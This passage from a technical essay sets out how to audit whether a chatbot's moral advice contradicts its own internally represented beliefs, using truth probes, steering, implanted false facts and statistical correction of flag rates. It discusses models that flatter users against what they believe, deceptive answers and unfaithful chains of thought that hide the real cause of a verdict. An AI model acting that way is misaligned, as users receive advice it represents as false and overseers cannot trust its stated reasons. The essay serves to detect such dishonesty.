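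The second row is the hardest to interpret. Two extra readings would help, though this procedure is untested. The auditor could probe the premise after the parent's question and before the model's answer. The auditor could also replace the answer with one that disapproves of the parent's decision because antibiotics don't help with colds, then probe the premise again. Suppose the readings are 0.2 in the neutral context, 0.3 after the question, 0.7 after the original answer and 0.1 after the replacement. The reading is then high only after an answer that asserts the premise, so the 0.7 is weak evidence that the model believed the premise when it gave the advice. If the reading is already 0.7 after the question, the auditor should look for something in the parent's message that could have changed the model's belief or role.

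For each reading, the report should give the full text before the statement, including the system prompt, and say whether the statement was in the user's turn or the model's. It should name the layer, token and model version, and say whether the auditor trained and calibrated the probe on that version in the same kind of context. It should also give readings for statements known to be true or false, placed after the same conversation. Some should be about unrelated facts and others about the conversation's topic, such as "Viruses cause colds", because Gemma's readings stayed accurate for general facts but reversed for the topic of the conversation.

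## Whether the probed belief influences the moral answer

Suppose the probe gives "Antibiotics help people recover from colds" a low reading in both contexts, but the chatbot still tells the parent they were right because antibiotics would cure the cold sooner. The model seems to have acted against its belief, but it may have produced the answer without using that belief, just as someone who knows the library is closed on Mondays can walk there on a Monday out of habit.

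The auditor has to ask separately whether the activations contain the information that antibiotics don't help, whether the verdict depends on that information, and whether the chatbot's stated reason matches what the verdict depends on. A probe can help answer only the first question. To answer the second, the auditor has to change how the model represents the premise and see whether the verdict changes.

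### Information the model doesn't use

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth probe and a model's output rely on the same information. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" deceptively when judging factual statements, and used the probe that Bürger and colleagues designed. They then used a sparse autoencoder to approximate each activation as a sum of a few learned vectors, called features, and ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

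When researchers removed features that ranked high for both the probe and the answer, the model's answer changed for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The researchers chose the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so a larger effect was to be expected. On statements they had not used for the rankings, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only features. Still, much of what this probe picked up had little influence on the model's answers.

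*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a linear probe on Minerva-7B separated true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. But removing the probe's direction from the activations restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it, and changed the output in only 3. Removing the direction associated with the false word restored the true answer in 11. Removing a truth direction takes information away instead of pushing the model towards the truth, so the failure to restore any true answers isn't very surprising. The small number of changed outputs is better evidence that the model wasn't using the direction.

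### Steering the premise

The most direct way to test whether the moral answer depends on the probed belief is to steer the model's internal representation of the premise while keeping the prompt fixed. No published study appears to have done this for a factual premise and a moral verdict, so the procedure below is a proposal.

The auditor places "Claim: Antibiotics help people recover from colds." before the parent's question, which provides tokens to steer. At the claim's full stop, the auditor adds a multiple of the difference-of-means truth direction $\theta$ to the activation $a$:

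$$a' = a + k\,\theta$$

This raises the reading by $k$ on the calibrated scale. If the premise's reading is 0.2, setting $k$ to 0.8 moves it to the average for true statements, and −0.2 moves it to the average for false ones. A direction learned from medical statements may work better than a general one, since Ying and colleagues found that their general truth direction slightly lowered the model's preference for correct answers.

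The auditor then records the log odds (logit) that the model says the parent was right, because percentages can hide an effect when the model almost always approves. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) steered eight models towards moral or self-serving choices. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering multiplied the odds of the intended choice by more than 11 but changed the probability of a moral choice by less than 3 percentage points.

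Testing several steering strengths is also worthwhile. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model's tendency to match a persona followed an S-shaped curve as steering grew stronger, so its log odds changed linearly. A steady slope in log odds across strengths is therefore more convincing evidence of influence than a jump at one strength.

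Testing random vectors of the same length shows how much any disturbance would change the verdict. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a direction separating rule-based from consequence-based moral questions shifted verdicts by an average of 1.72 log-odds, while two random vectors shifted them by 0.78 and 0.64. Disturbance alone could therefore account for over a third of such an effect.

Random controls aren't enough, though. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They scored every answer from three open models for both frameworks. Telling a model to apply one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's. But the two vectors had nearly the same effect on each score,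 differing by at most a few hundredths of a point, and often produced word-for-word identical answers. Most of each vector represented a request to apply *some* ethical framework.

A truth vector could fail in the same way, by making the model more approving of everything. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* found one direction that shifted verdicts about morality, manners and the quality of objects in all 14 models when added at the end of a prompt. The auditor should therefore add the truth vector only at the claim's tokens, and repeat the test with an unrelated claim, such as "Copper conducts electricity," in the same place.

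A second parent provides another control. This parent *refused* antibiotics for a child's cold and asks whether that was right. If the verdicts depend on the premise, steering it towards "true" should raise approval of the parent who insisted and lower approval of the one who refused. A vector that makes the model more agreeable would raise both. With $S_I$ and $S_R$ for the change in log odds per unit of $k$ in the two cases,

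$$\text{dependence} = \tfrac{1}{2}(S_I - S_R), \qquad \text{general approval} = \tfrac{1}{2}(S_I + S_R)$$

The figures below are invented.

| What the auditor steers | $S_I$ (insisted) | $S_R$ (refused) | Dependence | General approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics claim, truth direction | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Copper claim, truth direction | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Antibiotics claim, random directions (average) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

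A dependence of 0.8 would move a verdict from 50% approval to about 69%.

### What the result would mean

The auditor also needs to know whether the steering changed what the model represents, so they keep the same steering in place and ask the model whether antibiotics help with colds.

| Reply about colds | Moral verdicts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Change in opposite directions for the two parents | The verdicts depend on the premise |
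| Changes | Don't change | The verdicts don't depend on the premise, or something hides the dependence |
| Changes | Change the same way for both parents | The vector affects approval in general |
| Doesn't change | Don't change | The steering failed, so the test says nothing about dependence |

Even when the reply changes, the test could miss a verdict's dependence on the probed belief for several reasons. As in the fact-reversal test, the model may have a second sufficient reason for its verdict. It may recall the medical fact again while writing its answer, after the steered token. Or the verdict may already be at one extreme, so steering can't push it further in that direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) steered a model along a truth direction in 1,000 episodes at each strength, and the model answered truthfully in none of them. It had also answered truthfully in none before the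 steering, so the test could detect only an increase. The strongest steering in the main set was also under 9% of the typical size of an activation.

In the flagged case, the model represents the premise as false but approves anyway. If steering towards "true" makes it more approving and steering towards "false" makes it less so, the premise affects the answer, but something else, such as a tendency to please the parent, affects it more. This result is the best evidence of a model acting against a belief. If steering has no effect and the other explanations look unlikely, the model probably never used the belief. Making the model use it would then be a better remedy than training the model to resist flattery.

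### The nearest experiments

Existing work mostly steers values. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers along directions for moral concerns such as care and fairness. Sauter and Schirmer steer how strongly a model's verdicts respond to context, and can both weaken and induce the shifts their rewritten scenarios produced. But those shifts include the effects of emotional language, so they don't isolate the effect of a factual premise.

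Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, come closer to testing whether a belief influences moral answers. They found a direction along which three small models agree more strongly that they are conscious, steered the models along it, and asked survey questions about religion, values and wellbeing. Answers about values moved towards those of the American public. Whether a model is conscious is a disputed factual question, so the experiment steers something like a belief and measures its effect on values.

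However, the vector wasn't specific to that belief. On a scale from 0 to 10, it raised how much mind the models attributed to themselves from 2.17 to 7.04, and to technological objects from 1.88 to 6.82. After steering, the average for every category, including humans, was between 6.8 and 7.6. The vector may have pushed the models towards high ratings of mind for anything, and their answers about values may have changed separately. Kim and colleagues say that the causal pathway needs further study.

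### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied dependence in a setting where the right action is known. The model gpt-oss-20b moved through a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated where the model took itself to be, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The researchers inferred how much it valued each state from the moves it made. The belief–action gap for a move $a$ is

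$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

where $q$ is the probed belief about the current state $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows the move, and $g$ is the inferred value of that state. If the best move is worth 2 on average under the model's belief and it makes one worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5.

Across 3,194 decisions, the gap between the model's moves and its probed beliefs averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate move and 0.268 after the model had reasoned in writing. The probes identified the exact location 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and only 13.1% after it. So the moves fitted the probed beliefs better even though those beliefs had become vaguer. In three wall collisions that the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway.

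The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two stages, so the two averages may not be on quite the same scale. If a chatbot giving moral advice values pleasing the parent above everything else, approving is the best action under its values, so this measure would show no gap.

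Their interventions are more directly useful. Steering the activations towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Adding one sentence to the model's reasoning, saying that its second choice was correct, switched the preferred move in every case where the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence switched it in 9.6% of cases. An auditor who relied on steering alone would have badly underestimated how easily the choice could change. It therefore makes sense to reverse the medical fact in the prompt as well, and to doubt that the moral answer depends on the probed belief only if neither test shows an effect.

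### Whether stated probabilities account for choices

Asking a model for its belief also doesn't show whether that belief influences its answer. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probabilities that models state can explain their decisions. They used two settings of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks (heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children), each with 200 cases repeated five times. The model gave the probability that a patient had the condition in one conversation, and in a separate conversation it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or deferred.

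If the stated probability $p$ contains everything the model knows about the patient's true state $\theta$, its action $a$ should add nothing:

$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

For example, among patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of heart disease, those it diagnoses should be no more likely to have the disease than those it doesn't. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. The models' decisions drew on information that their stated probabilities left out, although rounding or random variation in the stated numbers could account for some of this. The failures were mostly small. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout.

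A second test checked whether higher probabilities consistently moved choices towards actions that suit a sick patient. This pattern was clear in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six more were compatible with a weaker version of it, and Llama-4 Scout's choices on the fever task violated it. Like Smolin and Wilder's method, these tests can't detect consistent misreporting.

The tests work with any measure of belief, so an auditor could use probe readings instead of stated probabilities. The auditor would need a few hundred medical claims, some true and some false, each paired with a parent who acted on it. If the model's approval of the parent predicts which claims are true even among claims with the same reading, the verdicts use information that the probe misses. If approval doesn't rise with the reading, the verdicts don't follow what the probe measures. If approval does rise, that wouldn't prove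 that the verdicts depend on the probed belief, because a familiar remedy might get both a higher reading and more approval.

### Implanted facts

All these tests need a case where the auditor already knows what the model believes, and implanting a false claim can provide one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to do this: putting the claim in a persuasive system prompt, editing the model's weights directly, and synthetic document fine-tuning, which was the most successful. For the fine-tuning, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true and had a language model turn it into varied articles, textbooks and papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

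The researchers measured the depth of a belief in three ways. *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't ask about it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature in code for a smart oven, and should allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs. *Robustness* is whether the model still believes the claim when challenged. The researchers told the model it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against it over four turns. *Representation* is whether probes classify the claim the same way they classify real knowledge.

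Prompted models generalized the claim well but often abandoned it when challenged. Direct editing did poorly throughout. Document training usually produced beliefs that withstood challenge, and in a test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning did little to weaken them. The depth of a belief depended heavily on how plausible the claim was.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Detected by a strict probe |
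|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | Never |
| Event the training data covers | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned | Yes |

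The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A belief that a model uses in one task but rejects in another is a poor test case for whether beliefs influence moral answers.

An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most implanted claims as true, both after document training and after prompting alone. Prompted models often dropped the claims when challenged, so in the audit, a high reading from such a probe can reflect a claim that the model accepts only temporarily. The strict probe in the table was trained on both true claims and implanted false ones, in a smaller model, and tested on claims it hadn't seen. It separated most implanted claims from real knowledge, but Slocum and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved them. The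 synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and the probe may have responded to that.

### A case with a known answer

So much of a model's training data contradicts "Antibiotics cure colds" that an implanted belief in it might stay shallow. A less familiar falsehood would work better, such as "Honey makes children's colds last longer." An auditor could implant this belief in one copy of a model, leave another copy unchanged, and ask both about a parent who gave honey to a four-year-old with a cold. Instructing the altered copy to reassure parents, and the unchanged copy to discourage home remedies, can then produce answers that go against each copy's belief.

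| Copy | Instruction | Answer | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted | None | You were wrong, because honey prolongs colds | No flag |
| Implanted | Reassure parents | You were right, because honey doesn't prolong colds | Flag |
| Unchanged | None | You were right, because honey doesn't prolong colds | No flag |
| Unchanged | Discourage home remedies | You were wrong, because honey prolongs colds | Flag |

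A probe that tracks truth instead of belief would score "honey prolongs colds" as false in every row, so it would be right both times for the unchanged copy and wrong both times for the implanted copy. The implanted copy is therefore the more informative half of the test. The auditor can also steer the honey premise in both copies and check whether the verdicts respond as expected.

This validation is only a proposal, but the trust-game study by Kumar and colleagues suggests that implanting morally relevant beliefs is practical.

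The auditor has to confirm that the model holds the implanted belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that this involves much the same problems as checking for any other belief. Using the audit's own probe would be circular, so the confirmation should come from tasks like the smart oven. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on the kind of documents used to implant a belief biases its activations towards their content, and a probe could detect this bias instead of the belief. Training another copy on an equal number of accurate synthetic documents about honey would help distinguish the bias from the belief.

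Testing the audit on one honey premise would give little evidence of how often it is wrong, and implanting dozens would require a separate training run for each. The model in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* would avoid those separate runs, because it is trained to accept whatever fact its prompt supplies. In simple questions, it acted on facts it had not been trained on, without naming the prompt as the source, 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. But when challenged, it abandoned these beliefs more often than models with separately implanted beliefs did, so this method is better suited to a large first trial than to a final validation.

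### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An auditor often takes the premise from the chatbot's stated reason or from its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts such an explanation as faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision. "You were right, because antibiotics cure colds" would be unfaithful if the parent's distress also affected the verdict.

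A common test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Young found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open models, and training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. Hints are a special case, since a model may be more likely to conceal a hint than to misdescribe an ordinary inference.

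The difficulty of the question seems to matter too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and other work in which models kept reasoning long after settling on an answer. The grid-world model also kept reasoning after it had settled, as its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. Where the text stated a choice, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. A parent's question about a cold takes little reasoning to answer, so the chatbot could easily settle on approval first and write the medical reason afterwards.

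*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the difference as one between two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and the other a shortcut that bypasses it. To look for a shortcut, the auditor can edit the chain of thought to say that antibiotics don't help, then let the model finish its answer. If the model still approves, the original medical reasoning probably wasn't necessary. *Position* (2026) proposes changing the factor that the model called decisive and checking whether its answer changes accordingly, which also works when the chain of thought is hidden. In the parent's case, this is the fact-reversal test applied to the stated reason.

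Many of a model's moral verdicts may not depend on the facts the model cites as reasons. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), adding a description of the consequences to a dilemma changed only about 12% to 16% of decisions in two models. The models may have already foreseen some of those consequences, but the result suggests that the rest of the dilemma often determines the verdict.

The auditor can look for the missing cause by varying the parent's message while keeping the medical facts the same. In one version the parent is anxious and hopes to hear they did well, and in another they ask neutrally. If the chatbot approves of the anxious parent and criticises the neutral one, citing the effects of antibiotics both times, then the parent's tone influences the verdict and the stated reason leaves that out. A low probe reading for the medical claim wouldn't explain the approval.

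## Scoring the comparison and tracing probe errors through it

To estimate how often a chatbot's advice conflicts with its own beliefs, an auditor needs a rule for deciding from probe readings when to flag a conflict, and needs to know how often that rule is wrong. Nobody has tested the rule proposed below.

### The scoring rule

1. List the answer's empirical premises as plain statements, leaving out value judgments and facts that only the user could know.
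2. Take calibrated, negation-averaged readings of each premise in the neutral and advice contexts. On this scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.
3. Set a band of readings that count as "no settled view", such as 0.35 to 0.65.
4. Flag every premise that reads below the band in either context, and note which.

The auditor can use statements that the model reliably accepts or rejects to help set the band. If the probe scores 10% of the accepted statements below the band's lower edge, the rule will wrongly flag about 10% of similar premises. Lowering the edge reduces false flags but misses more conflicts. The test statements should include plausible misconceptions, because the probe can score these close to 0.4 even when the model rejects them. The auditor should fix the band before scoring any answers.

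A reading inside the band is ambiguous. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, an uncalibrated score of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure or that the probe can't separate true from false in that region. To tell which, the auditor can check the probe's scores on similar statements. If it clearly separates other medical claims, a 0.5 for this one suggests that the model has no settled view. If most medical claims score about 0.5, the probe doesn't work on medicine and the reading gives no information about the model.

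In this invented example, the chatbot tells the parent, "You were right to insist. Antibiotics will clear the cold sooner, they hardly ever upset a child's stomach, and starting early stops a cold turning into an ear infection."

| Premise | Neutral | Advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics help people recover from colds | 0.20 | 0.25 | Flag in both contexts |
| Antibiotics rarely cause side effects in children | 0.50 | 0.60 | No settled view |
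| Taking antibiotics early in a cold prevents ear infections | 0.30 | 0.75 | Flag in the neutral context only |
| Colds can lead to ear infections in children | 0.95 | 1.00 | No flag |

The recovery premise is the better candidate for a real conflict, and the ear-infection premise needs further checks.

Reading each premise twice raises the chance of a wrong flag. If each reading wrongly fell below the band 10% of the time and the errors were independent, the rule would wrongly flag 19% of premises. The actual figure is probably lower, because both readings are of the same sentence and their errors probably overlap. The error rates in the rest of this section are for the whole rule rather than for a single reading.

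### What else could explain a flag

| Explanation | What it would mean for the recovery premise | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong premise | The answer neither states nor needs the claim | A second auditor reconstructs the argument independently, and the model answers the parent's question again several times |
| Probe error | The model accepts the claim but the probe reads it as false | Reword the claim, probe similar claims whose status is known, and ask the model directly in a separate conversation |
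| Context shift | The model's belief or role changed during the conversation | Compare readings before the answer, after it, and after a replacement answer that says the opposite |
| Unused belief | The model represents the claim as false, but this plays no part in the verdict | Steer the claim and reverse the fact in the prompt, then see whether the verdict changes |
| Real conflict | The model rejects the claim and relies on it anyway | The flag survives the other checks, and steering the claim changes the verdict |

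In the parent's case, the answer states the recovery premise outright, so the auditor can quickly rule out a wrong premise. Testing for an unused belief takes the most work and may be inconclusive, so some flags will remain unexplained. The report should count unused beliefs separately, because the answer still gave the parent a claim that the model represents as false.

### Why most flags can be false

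The rule's *sensitivity* is the share of real conflicts it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of other cases it leaves unflagged. These other cases include true premises, honest errors and premises on which the model has no settled view.

Suppose that 5% of premises involve a real conflict and that both rates are 90%. Out of 1,000 premises, the auditor would get these results:

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
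|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Anything else | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The rule flags 14% of premises, and only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, are real. Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, where the many healthy patients produce more false alarms than the few sick ones produce correct results. With $c$ for the true conflict rate, $s$ for sensitivity and $t$ for specificity, the standard formula, given in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, is

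$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{s\,c}{s\,c + (1-t)(1-c)}$$

About 8% of flags would be real if only 1% of premises involved a conflict, compared with 69% if 20% did. Raising specificity helps most when conflicts are rare. At a 5% conflict rate, a specificity of 99% would make 83% of the flags real, while perfect sensitivity with 90% specificity would make only 34% real.

Flagging whole answers makes this worse. If an answer has five premises and no conflicts, and probe errors are independent, the chance that it gets at least one flag is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. If the errors always occurred together, only 10% of such answers would be flagged, but each would get five flags and look like a serious case of dishonesty.

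A follow-up check can make flags much more reliable. Suppose the auditor asks the model about each flagged claim in a separate conversation, and the answers confirm 90% of the real conflicts and 10% of the false flags. Then 81% of the confirmed flags would be real. But if the wordings that cause probe errors also cause errors in the model's direct answers, the check might confirm half of the false flags, and only 46% of the confirmed flags would be real.

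### Correcting the flag rate

An auditor who wants to know how common conflicts are doesn't need to identify each one. The flag rate $f$ combines correct and false flags:

$$f = s\,c + (1-t)(1-c)$$

Solving for $c$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{f + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

For the example, this is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.05, which recovers the true rate of 5%.

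*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to HIV tests in East Africa. Twelve of 225 pregnant participants tested positive, or 5.3%. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, and correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the specificity figure comes from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

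Edwards and colleagues warn that the error rates must also hold in the group under study. An auditor might measure them on plain statements in the neutral context and then audit answers in the advice context, where the rates could differ. Throughout this table, the true conflict rate is 5% and the auditor assumes that both error rates are 90%.

| Actual rates in the advice context | Flag rate | Corrected estimate |
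|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 14% | 5% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 80% | 23.5% | About 17% |
| Sensitivity 30%, specificity 90% | 11% | About 1.3% |

All three estimates look plausible, so the auditor can't tell from them that the rates have changed. The fall in specificity makes conflicts look more than three times as common as they are, while a much larger fall in sensitivity hides about three-quarters of them.

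In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the same correction to the grades one language model gives another's answers. They show that it still works when the true rate differs between the calibration cases and the test cases, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. An auditor could therefore calibrate on a set in which half the cases are conflicts, even if the real rate is 5%.

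Comparing two chatbots is riskier than scoring one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of reusing one set of error rates for two models. Youden's $J$, defined as $s + t - 1$, is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its $J$ was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B. In one biology comparison, correcting both models' scores with shared error rates reversed their accuracy ranking with high confidence.

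The correction divides by $J$, so a small mismatch in the rates causes a large error when $J$ is small. A mismatch can matter even when $J$ is fairly high. Suppose a second chatbot has conflicts in only 3% of its premises, but the probe's specificity on it is 80%. Correcting with the first chatbot's rates would give an estimate of about 15%, making the second chatbot look much worse than the first, at 5%. Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model and checking the difference before comparing them.

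### Errors that follow the topic, the user or the answer

If a probe's errors are random and its error rates are known, the correction removes their average effect, and a larger sample reduces the remaining noise. Errors that depend on the subject of a premise don't average out, and they can make conflicts appear concentrated in whichever subject the probe handles badly.

Suppose half the premises are about medicine and half are about painful family matters, and the true conflict rate is 5% in both. Sensitivity is 90% for both, but specificity is 97% for medicine and 83% for family matters, because the probe gives unpleasant claims lower readings. The overall flag rate is 14%, and correcting it with the average sensitivity and specificity, both 90%, gives the right estimate of 5%. But applying those averages to each subject separately gives −3% for medicine and 13% for family matters. A developer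 might conclude that the chatbot is dishonest about families, when only the probe's specificity differs between the subjects.

Edwards and colleagues recommend using separate error rates when errors vary between groups. An audit would therefore need enough labelled cases for each moral topic. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, estimated one grader's specificity for a film catalogue from only three labelled examples. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero.

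Errors linked to the user's opinion are more serious, because they can hide the flattery the auditor is looking for. Factual probes are poor at detecting answers a model has changed to please the user. Training a probe only on such answers doesn't solve the problem. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained this way transferred poorly to ordinary facts.

In a hypothetical case, one chatbot has conflicts in 5% of its premises, none involving flattery, and the probe detects 90% of them. A second chatbot has conflicts in 8% of its premises, all caused by flattery, and the probe detects only 10% of them. If specificity is 90% for both, the probe flags 14% of the first chatbot's premises and 10% of the second's. The corrected estimates are 5% and 0%, so the chatbot that misleads more of its users gets the better score.

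A probe is even worse if it scores a claim as true because the model's answer contains it. Its readings then agree with the advice, so the model looks consistent however often the advice contradicts its other beliefs. If the probe did this for every answer, the advice context would produce no flags, and the formula would give (0 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or −12.5%.

An impossible result like this shows that something is wrong with the error rates, but not how many conflicts the probe missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined automated checks on chatbots that handle transactions. In one batch of conversations, the checker flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. According to the study, when a detector returns no positive results, no reweighting of them can recover the true number of defects.

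Partial following can be harder to notice, so a low flag rate in the advice context is evidence of consistency only if the probe also detects known conflicts placed in similar conversations.

### Why labelled facts aren't enough

The auditor needs answers that rely on claims the model is known to reject, to measure sensitivity, and answers that don't, to measure specificity. The second group should include honest errors, where the model relies on a false claim it believes. A list of true and false statements doesn't provide either kind of answer, because its labels record what is true, which may differ from what the model believes.

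The difference can distort the final estimate even when a probe performs well on labelled facts. Suppose a model relies on 1,000 premises, of which 50 are false claims it rejects, 50 are false claims it believes, and 900 are true claims it believes. A probe that tracks truth instead of belief, and is right 90% of the time about both true and false statements, would flag 45 of the conflicts, 45 of the honest errors and 90 of the true claims, or 18% of all premises. The correction changes this to 10%, which is the share of premises that are false, while the share that involve a conflict is 5%.

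Models with implanted facts can provide the missing honest errors, and the same models can provide conflicts when instructed to argue against their implanted beliefs. But an instruction may change a model's belief as well as its answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a test in which a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. The researchers found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen, and suggest that the prompt had changed what it believed about itself. Telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always worked when the prompt was more obviously fictional, such as one casting it as a secret agent.

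An auditor who labelled Gemini's claim to be Qwen as a known conflict might therefore be wrong. If a probe didn't flag the claim, the auditor would count a missed conflict, even though the probe could have read the model's changed belief correctly. When a model gives a moral answer under instruction, the auditor should withdraw the instruction and ask about the premise again. If the model returns to its earlier view, that is some evidence that it was only following the instruction, but not proof of what it believed while writing the answer.

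Staged conflicts may also be easier to detect than spontaneous ones, because a chatbot that follows an explicit instruction to reassure parents may process the false premise differently from one that flatters a worried parent unprompted. So sensitivity measured on staged cases is best treated as an optimistic estimate, unless the auditor can also confirm some conflicts that arose without instructions.

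### What a defensible report contains

A useful report would let someone else recalculate the result and see how much it depends on uncertain assumptions. An entry might look like the following, which uses invented figures.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Scope | 1,000 premises from 240 answers about children's health, one model version |
| Abstentions | 180 of these premises inside the "no settled view" band, and 60 others that the auditors couldn't word clearly |
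| Flags | 140 (14%): 80 in both contexts, 45 in the neutral context only, 15 in the advice context only |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 90% from 100 known conflicts, specificity 90% from 100 other cases, all in conversations like the ones audited |
| Corrected conflict rate | 5%, with a 95% range from 0% to about 12.5% |
| Follow-up | 13 of 40 randomly chosen flags survived every check |

The range is wide because the auditor has to estimate the error rates as well as the flag rate. If $n$ is the number of premises, $m_1$ the number of known conflicts and $m_0$ the number of other known cases, the standard error is approximately

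$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{s+t-1}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{(1-c)^2\,t(1-t)}{m_0} + \frac{c^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

With the figures above, this is 3.8 percentage points. The middle term, which comes from the uncertainty about specificity, accounts for 87% of the expression under the square root, so auditing more premises would barely narrow the range. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the calibration cases to suit the expected flag rate, here about six non-conflicts for each real conflict. Dividing the 200 cases in that ratio would reduce the margin from 7.5 points to 6.

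Lee and colleagues also work out when it is better to label a random sample of the test cases directly. By their formula, for a grader with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the correction is better only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a rate of 5%, establishing the real status of 200 randomly chosen premises would give a margin of about 3 points, less than half as wide as the one in the report. That is a strong reason to follow up random cases, including some without flags. But the follow-up checks can leave a case unresolved, and doctors or ordinary annotators can't label what a model believes.

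The raw flag rate should appear beside the corrected one so readers can see how much the correction changes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports both in its comparison of human and AI reviews of scientific papers, where a language model judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. It also gives the judge's sensitivity (87.1%) and specificity (96.8%). The corrected rate still doesn't show which flags are right. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a grader made 8 false positive and 16 false negative errors, but these partly cancelled, so the overall rate changed by only 4 points.

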